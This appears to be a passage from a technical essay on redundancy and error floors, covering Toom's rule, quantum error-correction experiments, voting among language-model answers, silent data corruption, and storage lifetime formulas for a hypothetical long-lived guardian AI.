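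The vote must be lopsided. If each cell took the majority of itself and all four neighbours, a corner cell of the block would have three 1s out of five, and the block would stay for ever. Noise produces blocks of every size somewhere on a large grid, and noise that favours 1s pushes the edges of a large block outwards at a steady speed. Lake and Ro point out that the rule must therefore push them back at a steady speed too. Toom's rule does this for blocks of any size. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) proves that many other lopsided votes also work.

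*Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) gives a general form of Toom's theorem. The theorem covers rules for updating cells that erase every finite patch of errors when there is no noise, and under which an extra error among a cell's neighbours never helps to correct the cell. If the noise is weak enough, the chance that any given cell is wrong always stays below a small fixed bound.

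That result is for an infinite grid. On a finite grid with sides of *m* cells, the stored bit eventually flips. *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács 2021) bounds the chance that a cell is wrong by 96ε plus a term that grows in proportion to time and shrinks exponentially with *m*. The bit's lifetime therefore grows exponentially with *m*, but the proof shows this only for ε below about 2 × 10⁻³⁷. Gács and Reif had reached 10⁻²⁸ by another method, a bound they called "ridiculously small", and Piotr Berman soon raised it to 10⁻⁷. Charles Bennett's simulations suggest that the rule works up to error rates near 5 per cent, so although the theorem proves that a threshold exists, its value has to be found by experiment.

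Such experiments can mislead if the grids are small. According to *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026), when conditions are too harsh for the memory, its lifetime grows exponentially with grid size at first but falls back to a plateau beyond a critical size. Someone who tested only smaller grids would see the growth the theorem predicts and wrongly conclude that it would continue.

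### Computing in a grid

Gács and Reif extended Toom's rule to whole computations. They take a row of *K* cells that would compute correctly for *T* steps without noise and replace each cell with a square sheet of copies. At every step, each sheet first corrects itself by a three-way vote like Toom's, and then the original computation advances one step across the sheets. The sides of a sheet need to be only slightly longer than log(*KT*), so each original cell needs a little more than log²(*KT*) copies, and the computation runs at its original speed.

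However, Gács argued in 1989 that the machine cannot be physically built at scale because it occupies three dimensions. Correcting an error is irreversible, so it turns a minimum amount of free energy into heat. Every cell needs its own energy supply and heat outlet, and he thought there was room for these only in a grid of at most two dimensions. His two-dimensional design needs only a constant factor of extra space, but it uses a complex hierarchy of cells that work in groups.

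Protecting data in a single row of cells is harder still. If each cell takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours, two adjacent errors keep each other from being corrected, and such pairs accumulate until the data are lost after about 1/ε² steps. Many researchers conjectured that any single row would eventually lose its data, whatever its rule. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, disproved this with a row that organises itself into blocks, which act as more reliable cells and form larger blocks. This organisation is stored only as data in the cells, so errors damage it too, and the row must repair it as well as the data it protects. Lake and Ro report that the design's complexity has made simulating it too daunting.

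### Quantum computers

In the late 1990s, Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or; Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek; and Alexei Kitaev proved threshold theorems for quantum computers, which store information in qubits that can be in combinations of 0 and 1. An unknown quantum state can't be copied, and measuring one generally disturbs it, so these machines can't correct errors by a vote among copies. Errors are also continuous, since a qubit can drift by any small amount. Quantum codes spread one qubit's state over several and measure only whether they still agree in certain ways. This reveals the error without revealing the data, and forces a small drift to become either no error or a definite one. Codes can also be nested, and each level roughly squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. If the threshold were 1 per cent and the physical rate 0.1 per cent, the error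 rate would be 10⁻⁴ after one level, 10⁻⁶ after two and 10⁻¹⁰ after three. Each level multiplies the number of qubits by a fixed factor, so the overhead grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. The theorem thus extends error correction to continuous errors, provided that the stored information can be put into one of a set of distinct coded forms. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (2024) traces one proof to classical work, namely Gács's row and an earlier row by Boris Tsirelson.

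A design can have more than one threshold. *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026) cites a one-dimensional automaton, by Marsan, Sablik and Törmä, whose ability to remember changes twice as noise increases. At one of those changes, adding noise must restore its memory. The paper itself proves that no algorithm can tell from the noise rate whether a fixed circuit remembers.

### What the theorems assume

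The assumptions below are common to most of the theorems. Some can be relaxed, and without others there is no theorem.

1. Every part errs less often than the threshold. Under Pippenger's condition the rate may vary from part to part and from moment to moment, as long as it stays below the limit. If ageing pushes it above the limit, the guarantee ends.

2. Faults are independent. The theorems for cellular automata survive a weaker condition, that any *k* given faults occur together with probability at most ε^*k*. Rare common causes break even this. Suppose that one event in 10¹² steps strikes every part at once, and ε is 0.005. The condition already fails for groups of six, because 0.005⁶ is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, and no number of copies can reduce the chance of failure per step below 10⁻¹².

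3. A part that errs works properly at the next step. Gács notes that permanent faults have had less general study, though he expects many of the techniques to carry over. Without replacement they cannot carry over for ever. If 1 per cent of the parts die each year, half are dead after 69 years, whether the machine began with a hundred or a billion.

4. Repair never stops, and it has a supply of energy. A short interruption is harmless if the correct values are still in a clear majority when repair resumes. In a long one the errors accumulate as they did in von Neumann's uncorrected loop, until there is nothing left to restore.

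5. All cells update together, on a reliable clock. Toom's rule survives without the clock, but the three-dimensional computer of Gács and Reif depends on it. Of four related memories that Lake and Ro tested, one loses its data without a clock even when there is no noise at all. Chakraborty and Lee proved that another of the four survives.

6. The input is correct. Pippenger's theorem allows each reading of an input bit to be wrong with some probability, so it tolerates noisy readings if their errors are independent. It gives no protection when the value is wrong at the source. Gács assumes that the first encoding is free of error, and adds that the output of one computation can become the input of the next without decoding, so the assumption need not be repeated at every stage.

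7. The design is correct. Von Neumann had to assume that faults never alter the wiring. Cellular automata reduce this to the assumption that faults never alter the update rule, which is itself delicate: *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) conjectures that a grid forgets if each cell picks at random, at every step, among the four versions of Toom's rule that face different corners, although each version is stable alone. No theorem relaxes the assumption that the intended computation is the right one, because each defines an error as a departure from what the fault-free machine would do.

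## Do errors fall exponentially in real machines, and where does the fall stop?

If the threshold theorems apply to real machines, each increase in redundancy should divide the error rate by about the same factor. Quantum chips are good for testing this because their parts fail often enough for an experiment to measure how fast errors fall. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that the best chips with many qubits had only recently reached 99.9 per cent accuracy in two-qubit operations, while many applications need fewer than one error in 10¹⁰.

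### Quantum chips

The distance of a code is the smallest number of faults that can turn one valid coded message into another without leaving a trace. Three copies of a bit form a code of distance 3, since it takes three flips to turn 000 into 111. A code of distance *d* can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 faults, so it takes (*d* + 1)/2 of them at once to defeat it. If *p* is the error rate of the physical qubits and *p*ₜ is the threshold, the error rate of the coded qubit is roughly proportional to

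(*p*/*p*ₜ)^((*d* + 1)/2).

The coded qubit is called a logical qubit, and its error rate is the logical error rate. Raising the distance by two means that one more fault must coincide to cause a logical error, which should divide the logical error rate by a constant factor, Λ ≈ *p*ₜ/*p*.

Google used a surface code, which lays the qubits out on a flat grid. Data qubits hold the protected state, and measure qubits between them check in every cycle whether their neighbours still agree. An ordinary computer, the decoder, uses these checks to work out which errors have probably occurred. On a chip with 105 qubits, the team ran one code of distance 7 and compared it with nine codes of distance 3 and four of distance 5 on parts of the same grid. Runs lasted up to 250 cycles of about a microsecond each, and the team did 100,000 runs for each duration.

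Each increase of two in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The team measured the table's rate for distance 7. The rates for distances 3 and 5 are calculated from that rate and the factor of 2.14, and the last row is the team's extrapolation.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Faults the code can correct | Logical error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 | 0.65% |
| 5 | 49 | 2 | 0.31% |
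| 7 | 97 | 3 | 0.143% |
| 27 | 1,457 | 13 | about 1 in a million |

The distance-7 qubit kept its state for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. When the team deliberately added errors, the logical error rate rose with an exponent only about 80 per cent as large as the formula's. They suspect that some errors on the chip are correlated.

A code that fails once in 700 cycles cannot reveal faults that occur once in a billion cycles. To look for these, the team ran a repetition code, which protects against only one type of quantum error at a time but reaches much lower error rates with the same number of qubits. They ran it at distance 29 on a 72-qubit chip for 2 × 10¹⁰ cycles, about five and a half hours of chip time, and used subsets of the data to represent smaller codes. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of 2 in distance divided the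 logical error rate by 8.4. At that rate, the nine further steps to distance 29 would have divided it by another 200 million.

Instead, the curve began to flatten above distance 15 and approached a floor of about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. (The full distance-29 code made no errors, which the team puts down to luck in decoding the worst events.) During the run, six bursts of errors each struck around 30 neighbouring qubits at once and died away over about 400 microseconds. They came roughly once an hour, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per cycle, which is close to the floor. At this floor a quantum memory loses its data about every three hours, and making the code larger does not help.

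An earlier Google chip had an error floor of about 10⁻⁶ because high-energy particles struck it roughly every ten seconds. Adding qubits would not have lowered that floor either. Google lowered it with gap engineering, which involved redesigning the Josephson junctions (thin barriers in each qubit). The cause of the remaining hourly bursts of errors was unknown, and *Beyond NISQ* (2025) warned that other types of quantum computer would probably have unexplained rare events of their own.

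Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, traced the bursts to radiation again. A particle that hits the chip sends out vibrations that break up the paired electrons carrying current in the superconductor. On older chips the fragments, known as quasiparticles, tunnelled through the junctions and drained the qubits' energy. Gap engineering blocks them with an energy barrier, but the particle still creates them. The team measured 60 qubits every five microseconds for two hours and detected 101 bursts, an average of one every 71 seconds. Quasiparticles near a junction still lowered the qubit's frequency, by up to 3 megahertz, for about a millisecond. A 1-megahertz shift is enough to turn a qubit's phase through a full circle within one cycle of error correction.

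The team also ran a repetition code beside the monitored qubits, and its errors rose at the same places and times as the phase errors. Most of these bursts are presumably milder than the hourly ones, since they are about 50 times as frequent. But the experiment is good evidence that Google had blocked the most damaging effect of radiation and then run into a weaker one. *Iterative Decoding of Stabilizer Codes under Radiation-Induced Correlated Noise* (March 2026) still described the bursts as a significant challenge. It proposes that the decoder estimate the density of quasiparticles from the stream of checks and use the estimate to adjust its corrections.

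Other groups have also seen errors fall with distance. In 2025, He, Lin and colleagues published a second surface code below the threshold (cited in *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction*, 2026). *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports the same trend on a cloud-accessible IBM chip, though only for selected patches of the chip. In silicon, *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* (2026) found that a distance-5 repetition code erred 4.7 times less often than distance-3 codes. It also recorded unexplained fluctuations in the error rate. Its logical error rate was about 5 in 1,000, far too high to reveal a floor near 10⁻¹⁰. Since 2024, researchers have made more progress in explaining Google's floor than in lowering it.

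All of these experiments store a state, and computing with it is harder. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) carried out three basic operations on logical qubits of distance 3 and simulated larger codes. At the chip's present error rates, the simulated operations were in a crossover zone, where increasing the distance did not clearly reduce errors. With physical error rates halved, all three operations improved clearly with distance.

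Redundancy can increase errors when the code does not correct the type of fault that occurs. Some designers build repetition codes from "cat qubits", which store a bit in the light field of a resonator so that bit flips are very rare. The code then has to correct only phase flips. But a bit flip can happen in any of the code's *d* cat qubits, so the chance of an uncorrected flip is *d* times the chance for one cat. Designers hoped to make that chance negligible by putting more photons into each cat. *Photon-stimulated decay of χ-matched ancillas causes unheralded bit flips in bosonic codes* (2026) found that the operations used for error correction cause bit flips at a rate proportional to the number of photons. Each cat therefore has a best number of photons, and adding more increases the errors.

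Correlated faults do not always create a floor. In a model of silicon qubits with correlated noise, *Scaling of silicon spin qubits under correlated noise* (2026) found that a code of distance 13 still reaches a logical error rate below 10⁻¹⁰, with no more qubits than uncorrelated noise would require. The model fixes the physical error rate at 1 per cent per cycle and, for the repetition code, assumes perfect checks. A radiation burst is different because it suddenly raises the error rate of many qubits at once, possibly far above the threshold.

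### Voting among answers from a language model

A large language model (LLM) usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Repeated answers can therefore be treated as replicas and put to a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

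In earlier tests, LLMs went wrong after a few hundred moves at most. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves would have roughly a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues therefore gave each move to a separate call of the model. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had *k* more votes than any other.

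Suppose the right answer has probability *p* each time and competes with a single wrong answer. The chance that the right one wins is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 0.1 per cent chance of any error in the whole puzzle. The lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* log *s*. The theorems give the same growth for circuits of noisy gates. The table applies the voting formula to larger puzzles, with a target of a 95 per cent chance of no errors.

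| Disks | Moves | Lead needed if the model errs 1 time in 1,000 | Lead needed if it errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 3 | 8 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4 | 11 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 5 | 14 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 | 22 |

The last row is the 64-disk puzzle from the legend, which would take monks about 585 billion years to finish. If the errors were independent, a lead of seven votes would be enough for the whole puzzle.

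This calculation depends on splitting the task into small steps. If each call has to make many moves, two calls will rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the number of calls needed to get enough matching votes rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and a lead of three votes. The system finished without an error, although the model errs about once in 1,000 short answers. One perfect run of a million moves shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about three in a million, so it can't confirm a rate of one in a billion. Better evidence is that the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts.

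All the votes come from the same model, so their independence is doubtful. In a preliminary test, two runs on the same 10,000 moves had no move that was wrong in both. In the full puzzle, though, the first two answers were both wrong more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent. Many of these double errors involved answers that were very long or badly formatted. Once an answer passed about 700 tokens (pieces of words), its chance of being wrong rose to around 10 per cent. The system therefore discarded every answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format and asked again, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of double errors.

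One move, number 10,241, still took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the paper's sample answers for the two losing candidates, the model read one list backwards and mistook the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal. One answer wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and the other wrote it at the end. The system counted only exact matches as votes for the same answer, so the shared mistake was split between two candidates. If both answers had written it the same way, their votes would have been combined against the right answer.

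The right answer won because it was still the most common. Where a model favours a wrong answer, voting makes the error almost certain. If the right answer has a 40 per cent chance against one rival, it wins 23 per cent of the time when the vote requires a lead of three, and less than 2 per cent of the time when it requires a lead of ten. Von Neumann found the same kind of threshold, and here a single move on the wrong side of it is enough to make the whole task fail.

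The experiment tested only whether the model could carry out a known plan. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and every step had exactly one correct answer in a fixed format. They have begun to extend the method to tasks where the model must also find the steps, by taking a vote among model calls on how to split a problem. In a first trial, the extended method multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached the 95 per cent target for six-digit numbers, but these problems also have a single right answer. A guardian AI would have to make judgements such as whether a new technology was dangerous enough to ban, and it is unclear how to divide such a judgement into small steps that a model usually gets right.

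### Processors that compute wrongly without an alarm

Ordinary processors are far more reliable than qubits or language models, and most software is written on the assumption that they either compute correctly or stop. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) call this assumption a fiction in *Cores that don't count*. Google had found processor cores, the units that execute instructions, that passed the manufacturer's tests but then occasionally produced wrong results without any signal. These cores, which Google calls "mercurial", are extremely rare, but a large fleet of servers contains enough of them to cause a recognisable problem, and a small change to a program can greatly alter how often they err.

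Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent data corruptions at scale*, described the same problem at Meta, where one core gave wrong results for a power function. The faults they studied recur more consistently and more often than the random errors that radiation causes. Their sources include timing errors, manufacturing variations and wear, and the problem grows as manufacturers pack transistors more densely.

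A checksum does not catch such an error, because it is computed from whatever the processor produced. Suppose a core multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 41. The program stores 41 along with a checksum computed from it, and every later check passes because the stored number has not changed. If the system copies the number to fifteen disks, all fifteen will agree on 41. Error-correcting memory has the same limitation, since it protects numbers while they are stored but cannot detect whether they were right when they were written.

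Repeating a calculation catches an error only if something changes between runs. A defective core that fails consistently may give the same wrong answer twice. Such a core violates the assumption in most threshold theorems that a part that errs works properly at the next step. It also undermines Gray's paired modules, which rely on a module stopping when it errs. A second core with a different defect, or none, would expose the mistake, but this requires doing the calculation twice.

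Training large AI models is especially exposed because it uses many chips for a long time. If one chip in 100,000 were defective in this way (an illustrative figure), a training run on 50,000 chips would have a 39 per cent chance of using at least one. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied the effect on real faulty machines that a cloud company's automatic checks had removed from service. They trained the same models on these and on healthy machines, with the software set up so that any difference had to come from the hardware. Most of the disturbances were small. Some caused sudden jumps in the training loss, the measure of how badly the model is doing, and some led the model to settle on different weights.

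The jumps are the easier problem. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a detector that looks for harmful updates to a model's weights and recomputes the latest training step when it finds one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. However, recomputing on the same defective chip might repeat the error, and a detector of conspicuous damage may miss a small error that changes the weights without causing a jump. A more thorough remedy is to have two units do the same work and compare the results. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites SpareTrain, a system that aims to do this for LLM training with little overhead.

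An undetected error of this kind would end up in a guardian AI's weights before anyone made the first copy, so every replica would contain the error and still pass its checksum check.

### What sets the floor

A simple formula describes the measurements on quantum chips. With *N* parts per protected bit, the chance of failure per step is roughly

*A* exp(−*cN*) + *B*,

where *A* and *c* depend on the faults that the redundancy can correct, and *B* is the rate of failures caused by everything else. As *N* grows, the first term vanishes and *B* remains. On Google's repetition code, *B* is about the rate of the radiation bursts. For votes among language-model answers, it is the chance of reaching a question on which the model prefers a wrong answer. For replicated files, it includes the rate at which processors write wrong results into the file. With cat qubits, *B* itself increases with *N*.

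An error floor can stay hidden until engineers remove the one above it. While particles were disturbing Google's older chip every ten seconds, nobody could have seen events that happened once an hour. Finding them took five and a half hours of running a better chip. Finding an event that happens once a century would take about a century of machine time, or a year on a hundred machines. Google and Meta came to notice their defective cores by running large fleets. But adding machines speeds up the search only for faults that strike machines separately. If an event strikes all the machines at once, running a hundred of them for a year provides only one year of observation.

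## How much longer does data last with each added copy?

Each extra copy should multiply a storage system's lifetime by a roughly constant factor until the system reaches the error floor. That factor depends on how often copies fail and how quickly they are replaced. The opening example of three copies assumed one repair at the end of each year, but real systems start a repair when a failure is detected. The file is then lost only if the last good copy fails before any of the others is restored.

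### The lifetime formula

Suppose a system keeps *n* replicas of a file. Each replica fails at rate λ, so it lasts 1/λ on average, and replacing it takes 1/μ on average. Failures are independent, replicas are repaired in parallel, and μ is much larger than λ.

1. Each replica works for about 1/λ, stays out of service for about 1/μ, and then works again. It is out of service for a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the time, which is nearly λ/μ.
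2. The file is in danger when only one replica still works. Any given *n* − 1 replicas are all out of service together for a fraction (λ/μ)^(*n*−1) of the time. The survivor can be any of the *n* replicas, so the dangerous state takes up *n*(λ/μ)^(*n*−1) of the time.
3. In that state the survivor fails at rate λ. The system therefore loses the file at a rate of *n*λ^*n*/μ^(*n*−1), and the mean time to failure is one divided by this:

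μ^(*n*−1) / (*n*λ^*n*).

Going from *n* copies to *n* + 1 multiplies the lifetime by μ/λ, with a small correction factor of *n*/(*n* + 1). The table applies the formula to disks that fail on average once every 10,000 hours.

| Copies | Repair takes a week | Repair takes a day | Repair takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 34 years | 240 years | 5,700 years |
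| 3 | 1,300 years | 66,000 years | 38 million years |
| 4 | 60,000 years | 21 million years | 285 billion years |
| 5 | 2.9 million years | 6.9 billion years | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ years |

For data to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, its mean lifetime must be about 100 billion years. Four copies reach that with hourly repair. Daily repair requires six copies, which last 2.4 trillion years on average.

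Faster repair can extend the data's lifetime as much as an extra copy, because the lifetime grows as the repair rate to the power *n* − 1. If repair takes a day, an owner of two copies would have to cut it to about five minutes to match the benefit of a third. With three copies, cutting it to 1.4 hours is as good as adding a fourth, and with five, cutting it to 5.6 hours is as good as adding a sixth. With five copies, doubling the repair time divides the lifetime by 16.

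The formula also assumes that lost replicas are rebuilt in parallel. If a technician rebuilds them one at a time, the lifetime shrinks by a factor of (*n* − 1)!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n* − 1. That factor is 1 with two copies and 24 with five. Resch and Volvovski (2013), in *Reliability Models for Highly Fault-tolerant Storage Systems*, found a related weakness in the model that engineers commonly use. It works for RAID 5, a disk arrangement that survives the loss of any one disk, but fails for systems that survive two or more losses, such as those with three copies.

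### Gray's disks in the field

For two copies the formula is μ/(2λ²), which gives the 240 years worked out earlier for the pair of disks Gray described. Gray had estimated over 1,000 years. Tandem's customers ran more than 20,000 disks for seven months, over 100 million disk-hours, and reported 19 cases in which both disks of a pair failed. Gray concluded from these reports that a pair lasts more than 5 million hours, or about 570 years, and thought this close enough to his estimate.

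But he seems to have divided disk-hours by 19 when he should have divided pair-hours. If all the disks were in pairs, there were only about 50 million pair-hours, and dividing those by 19 gives 2.6 million hours, or 300 years. That is much closer to the formula's result than to the figure in his text. The formula predicts 24 double failures over those pair-hours, and if customers reported about three quarters of the outages caused by hardware, as Gray believed, the true number was about 25.

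Some of this agreement must be luck. Repairs usually took less than a day, which should have made double failures rarer than predicted, while the slight dependence between failures should have made them more common. He classed 12 of the 19 as "infant mortality", meaning recurring problems in new products, which both disks of a pair might share. Without those 12, a pair lasted about 800 years.

So the formula works for two copies over months, but a guardian AI would need it to work for many more copies over a far longer time.

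### A petabyte for a billion years

Finnveden calculated how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) of data for a billion years. He uses a published error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. His system stores each bit several times and repairs the copies by majority vote once a day.

With three copies, the chance of a wrong majority is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 6.75 × 10⁻²² per day. Multiplying by the 3.65 × 10¹¹ days in a billion years gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit, which is no longer negligible when multiplied by the number of bits.

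| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit survives a billion years | Expected wrong bits in the petabyte | Chance that the whole petabyte survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | about half of them | practically zero |
| 3 | all but 2.5 in 10 billion | 2 million | practically zero |
| 5 | all but 1.2 in 10²⁰ | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

To protect against larger accidents, such as an earthquake or an operator erasing the wrong file, Finnveden relies on copies at distant sites, as in *AGI and Lock-in*. He supposes that each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its copy on any given day, which he thinks is too pessimistic for a careful owner, and that the owner notices at once and replaces the copy within a day. The chance that all five sites lose their copies on the same day is then 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, and the chance that at least one copy survives over a billion years is 99.96 per cent. Keeping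 five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

The lifetime formula gives a slightly lower figure, 99.8 per cent, because it also includes losses that overlap without falling on the same calendar day, which are five times as common. But the 25-fold storage is more than the job requires. Five sites with one copy each already allow a five-way vote, and if each site keeps checksums, the other sites can supply a good copy of any damaged part.

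Finnveden grants himself a good deal:

- A working civilisation supplies electricity and replaces hardware before it wears out. He says that error correction would not help a disk left untouched until it lost its magnetism.
- The machines that take the vote make practically no errors of their own.
- Owners notice the loss of a site immediately.
- Sites fail independently, so no single event reaches them all.

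He replies to the first point that the essential parts of the civilisation can run on hardware with the same protection. The system's failure rate then also depends on the people or machines that make the hardware, and the calculation includes no figure for them.

Finnveden's flip rate looks reasonable. In *Bit Preservation* (2010), David Rosenthal of Stanford University Libraries describes a test at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, in which a program wrote 9.7 × 10¹⁶ bytes to storage and checked them over six months. About 1.2 bytes in a billion had become permanently wrong with no recorded error, roughly half Finnveden's rate. But the result for five copies depends on the cube of the rate, so a rate ten times higher would cut the petabyte's chance of survival from 99.99 to about 91 per cent. At the original rate, monthly resets would have a similar effect, and yearly resets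 would leave about 13 wrong bits on average.

A daily reset requires reading each copy of the petabyte every day, at about 93 gigabits per second. An archive can also fail for lack of money. At the San Diego Supercomputer Center, one petabyte on disk cost about 1.05 million dollars a year in 2008. Rosenthal calculates that if costs fell by 30 per cent a year, 3.5 million dollars would keep an extra copy for ever. If costs stop falling, the extra copy will keep costing about a million dollars a year.

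Finnveden argues that a civilisation could use this much redundancy without losing out to less careful rivals, because it needs to give 24/25 of the storage to redundancy only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, and protecting these takes little storage overall. This seems right as far as storage is concerned.

### Damage that nobody has noticed

The lifetime formula counts repair time from the moment of failure, but nobody can start repairing a latent fault, which is damage that has gone unnoticed, until somebody looks for it. According to Rosenthal, a study of more than 1.5 million disks made by the storage company NetApp recorded over 400,000 incidents of silent corruption in 41 months. In more than 30,000 of them, the system detected the damage only when it was rebuilding a failed disk and needed the data.

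The remedy is an audit, a regular pass through the stored data to find damage and repair it from a good replica. A fault that occurs at a random time stays hidden, on average, for half the time between audits. The table applies this to Gray's pair of disks, pessimistically assuming that every fault is latent. It uses the fuller formula for two disks, (μ + 3λ)/(2λ²), because slow detection makes μ small.

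| Time between audits | Average time a fault stays hidden | Mean lifetime of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Owner notices every fault at once | none | 240 years |
| A day | 12 hours | 160 years |
| A month | 15 days | 16 years |
| A year | 6 months | 3 years |
| No audits | until the data are gone | 1.7 years |

Without audits, a second disk extends the 1.1 years that one disk lasts by only half. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah, Rosenthal and colleagues (2006) built a simple model of latent faults and concluded that these faults are "quite dangerous" over long periods. Making visible faults rarer does not help if it makes latent ones much more common. They preferred disks to tape for replicated archives and found that adding replicas does little good unless the replicas also become more independent.

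Rosenthal notes that the extra reading in audits may wear the equipment, and that the software that audits and repairs the data will contain bugs, some of which can destroy data. One group of researchers examined the full range of methods in use for RAID and found that all of them had flaws that could lose data.

Latent faults are most worrying in data that a guardian AI hardly ever uses. Instructions for an emergency that comes once in 10,000 years could be wrong for most of that time without affecting anything the system does, so ordinary operation would not reveal the damage. An audit can check for it by comparing the instructions' bits with those of other replicas.

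### What a mean lifetime leaves out

Storage engineers call the average lifetime in these formulas the mean time to data loss. Greenan, Plank and Wylie (2010), in *Mean time to meaningless*, argue that the field should abandon it. The designers of one archive estimated a mean of 1,400 years for their system, but that is an average over an infinite period. It does not give the chance of loss in the first ten years, which is what an owner wants to know. Rosenthal gives the example of ten imaginary machines, of which three lose data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million. Their mean lifetime is 2.4 million years, yet the chance that a given machine loses data within a year is 30 per cent.

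The lifetime formula avoids this problem by assuming a constant failure rate, so a long mean does imply a small early risk. Greenan and colleagues dispute that assumption. Disks fail at rates that change with age, and damaged sectors, the small blocks in which a disk stores data, tend to occur close together in space and time. The usual model also has no memory, so it treats repairing one disk as if it made all the others new, and a second failure as if it cancelled the progress of the first repair.

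They prefer to simulate many systems, draw failure and repair times from realistic distributions, and report the expected number of bytes lost per terabyte over a stated period. In their example, eight one-terabyte disks that can survive the loss of one run for ten years with regular audits. The usual model gives a mean time to data loss of 37.6 years, which implies about 270 losses among 1,000 such arrays in ten years. The simulation counted 183 double failures. Over this period, which is shorter than the mean, the usual model overestimated losses by a factor of about 1.5, a modest error for this subject.

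An earlier study by Amer and his co-authors is also more favorable to the mean. It compared five arrangements of disks and found that the mean generally predicts the long-term reliability of repairable arrays well, though it underestimates their reliability in the early years. A new array starts with every disk working, so it needs several failures before it can lose any data. But the study tested a shortcut against an exact solution of the same model, so it could not show whether real disks behave as the model assumes.

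Better evidence comes from Backblaze, a company that rents out online storage and publishes daily records of its disks. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, found 31,881 failures among 504,624 drives in 2.0 million drive-years. That is about 1.6 per cent a year, a far lower rate than for Gray's disks. At that rate, with a one-day repair, the lifetime formula gives 720,000 years for two copies and 11 billion years for three.

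The records also show that those numbers are unreliable. A failure rate of 1.6 per cent a year implies an average drive life of 63 years, but only 2 per cent of the recorded operating time comes from drives more than eight years old. Models whose predictions match for the next three years differ by up to 18 percentage points in their estimates of the chance of surviving fifteen years.

Forecasts of drive failures are much less reliable when they ignore differences between good and bad years. Amer and Long forecast yearly failures for 169 combinations of drive model and year, using ranges that should have contained the true count 95 per cent of the time. Ranges that left out year-to-year variation contained it only 44 per cent of the time. Ranges that allowed for good and bad years, both for the whole fleet and for single drive models, contained it 92 per cent of the time.

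The rate of data loss depends on λ^*n*, so a bad year that affects every copy does far more harm than its effect on the average failure rate suggests. Suppose a drive model fails at 1 per cent a year in nine years out of ten and at 10 per cent in the tenth, an average of 1.9 per cent. Data loss is then about 15 times as frequent with three copies on that model as it would be at a constant 1.9 per cent, and about 400 times as frequent with five. Extra copies still help, but much less than they would at a constant rate.

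Amer and Long found the same sensitivity when they simulated arrays of disks. Replacing one drive model with another changed the estimated risk of data loss by four orders of magnitude, and letting drives share periods of high risk could also raise it greatly. They stress that the records contain no measurement of how often Backblaze actually lost data.

### Why no test can confirm the figure

Rosenthal measures reliability by the half-life of a bit, the time after which it has a 50 per cent chance of having flipped. An even chance of keeping a petabyte intact for a century requires a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. The CERN test implied a half-life of at most 200 million years for a single copy on the systems of that time. Finnveden's figure of a 99.99 per cent chance of keeping a petabyte intact for a billion years corresponds to a half-life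 of about 5 × 10²⁸ years.

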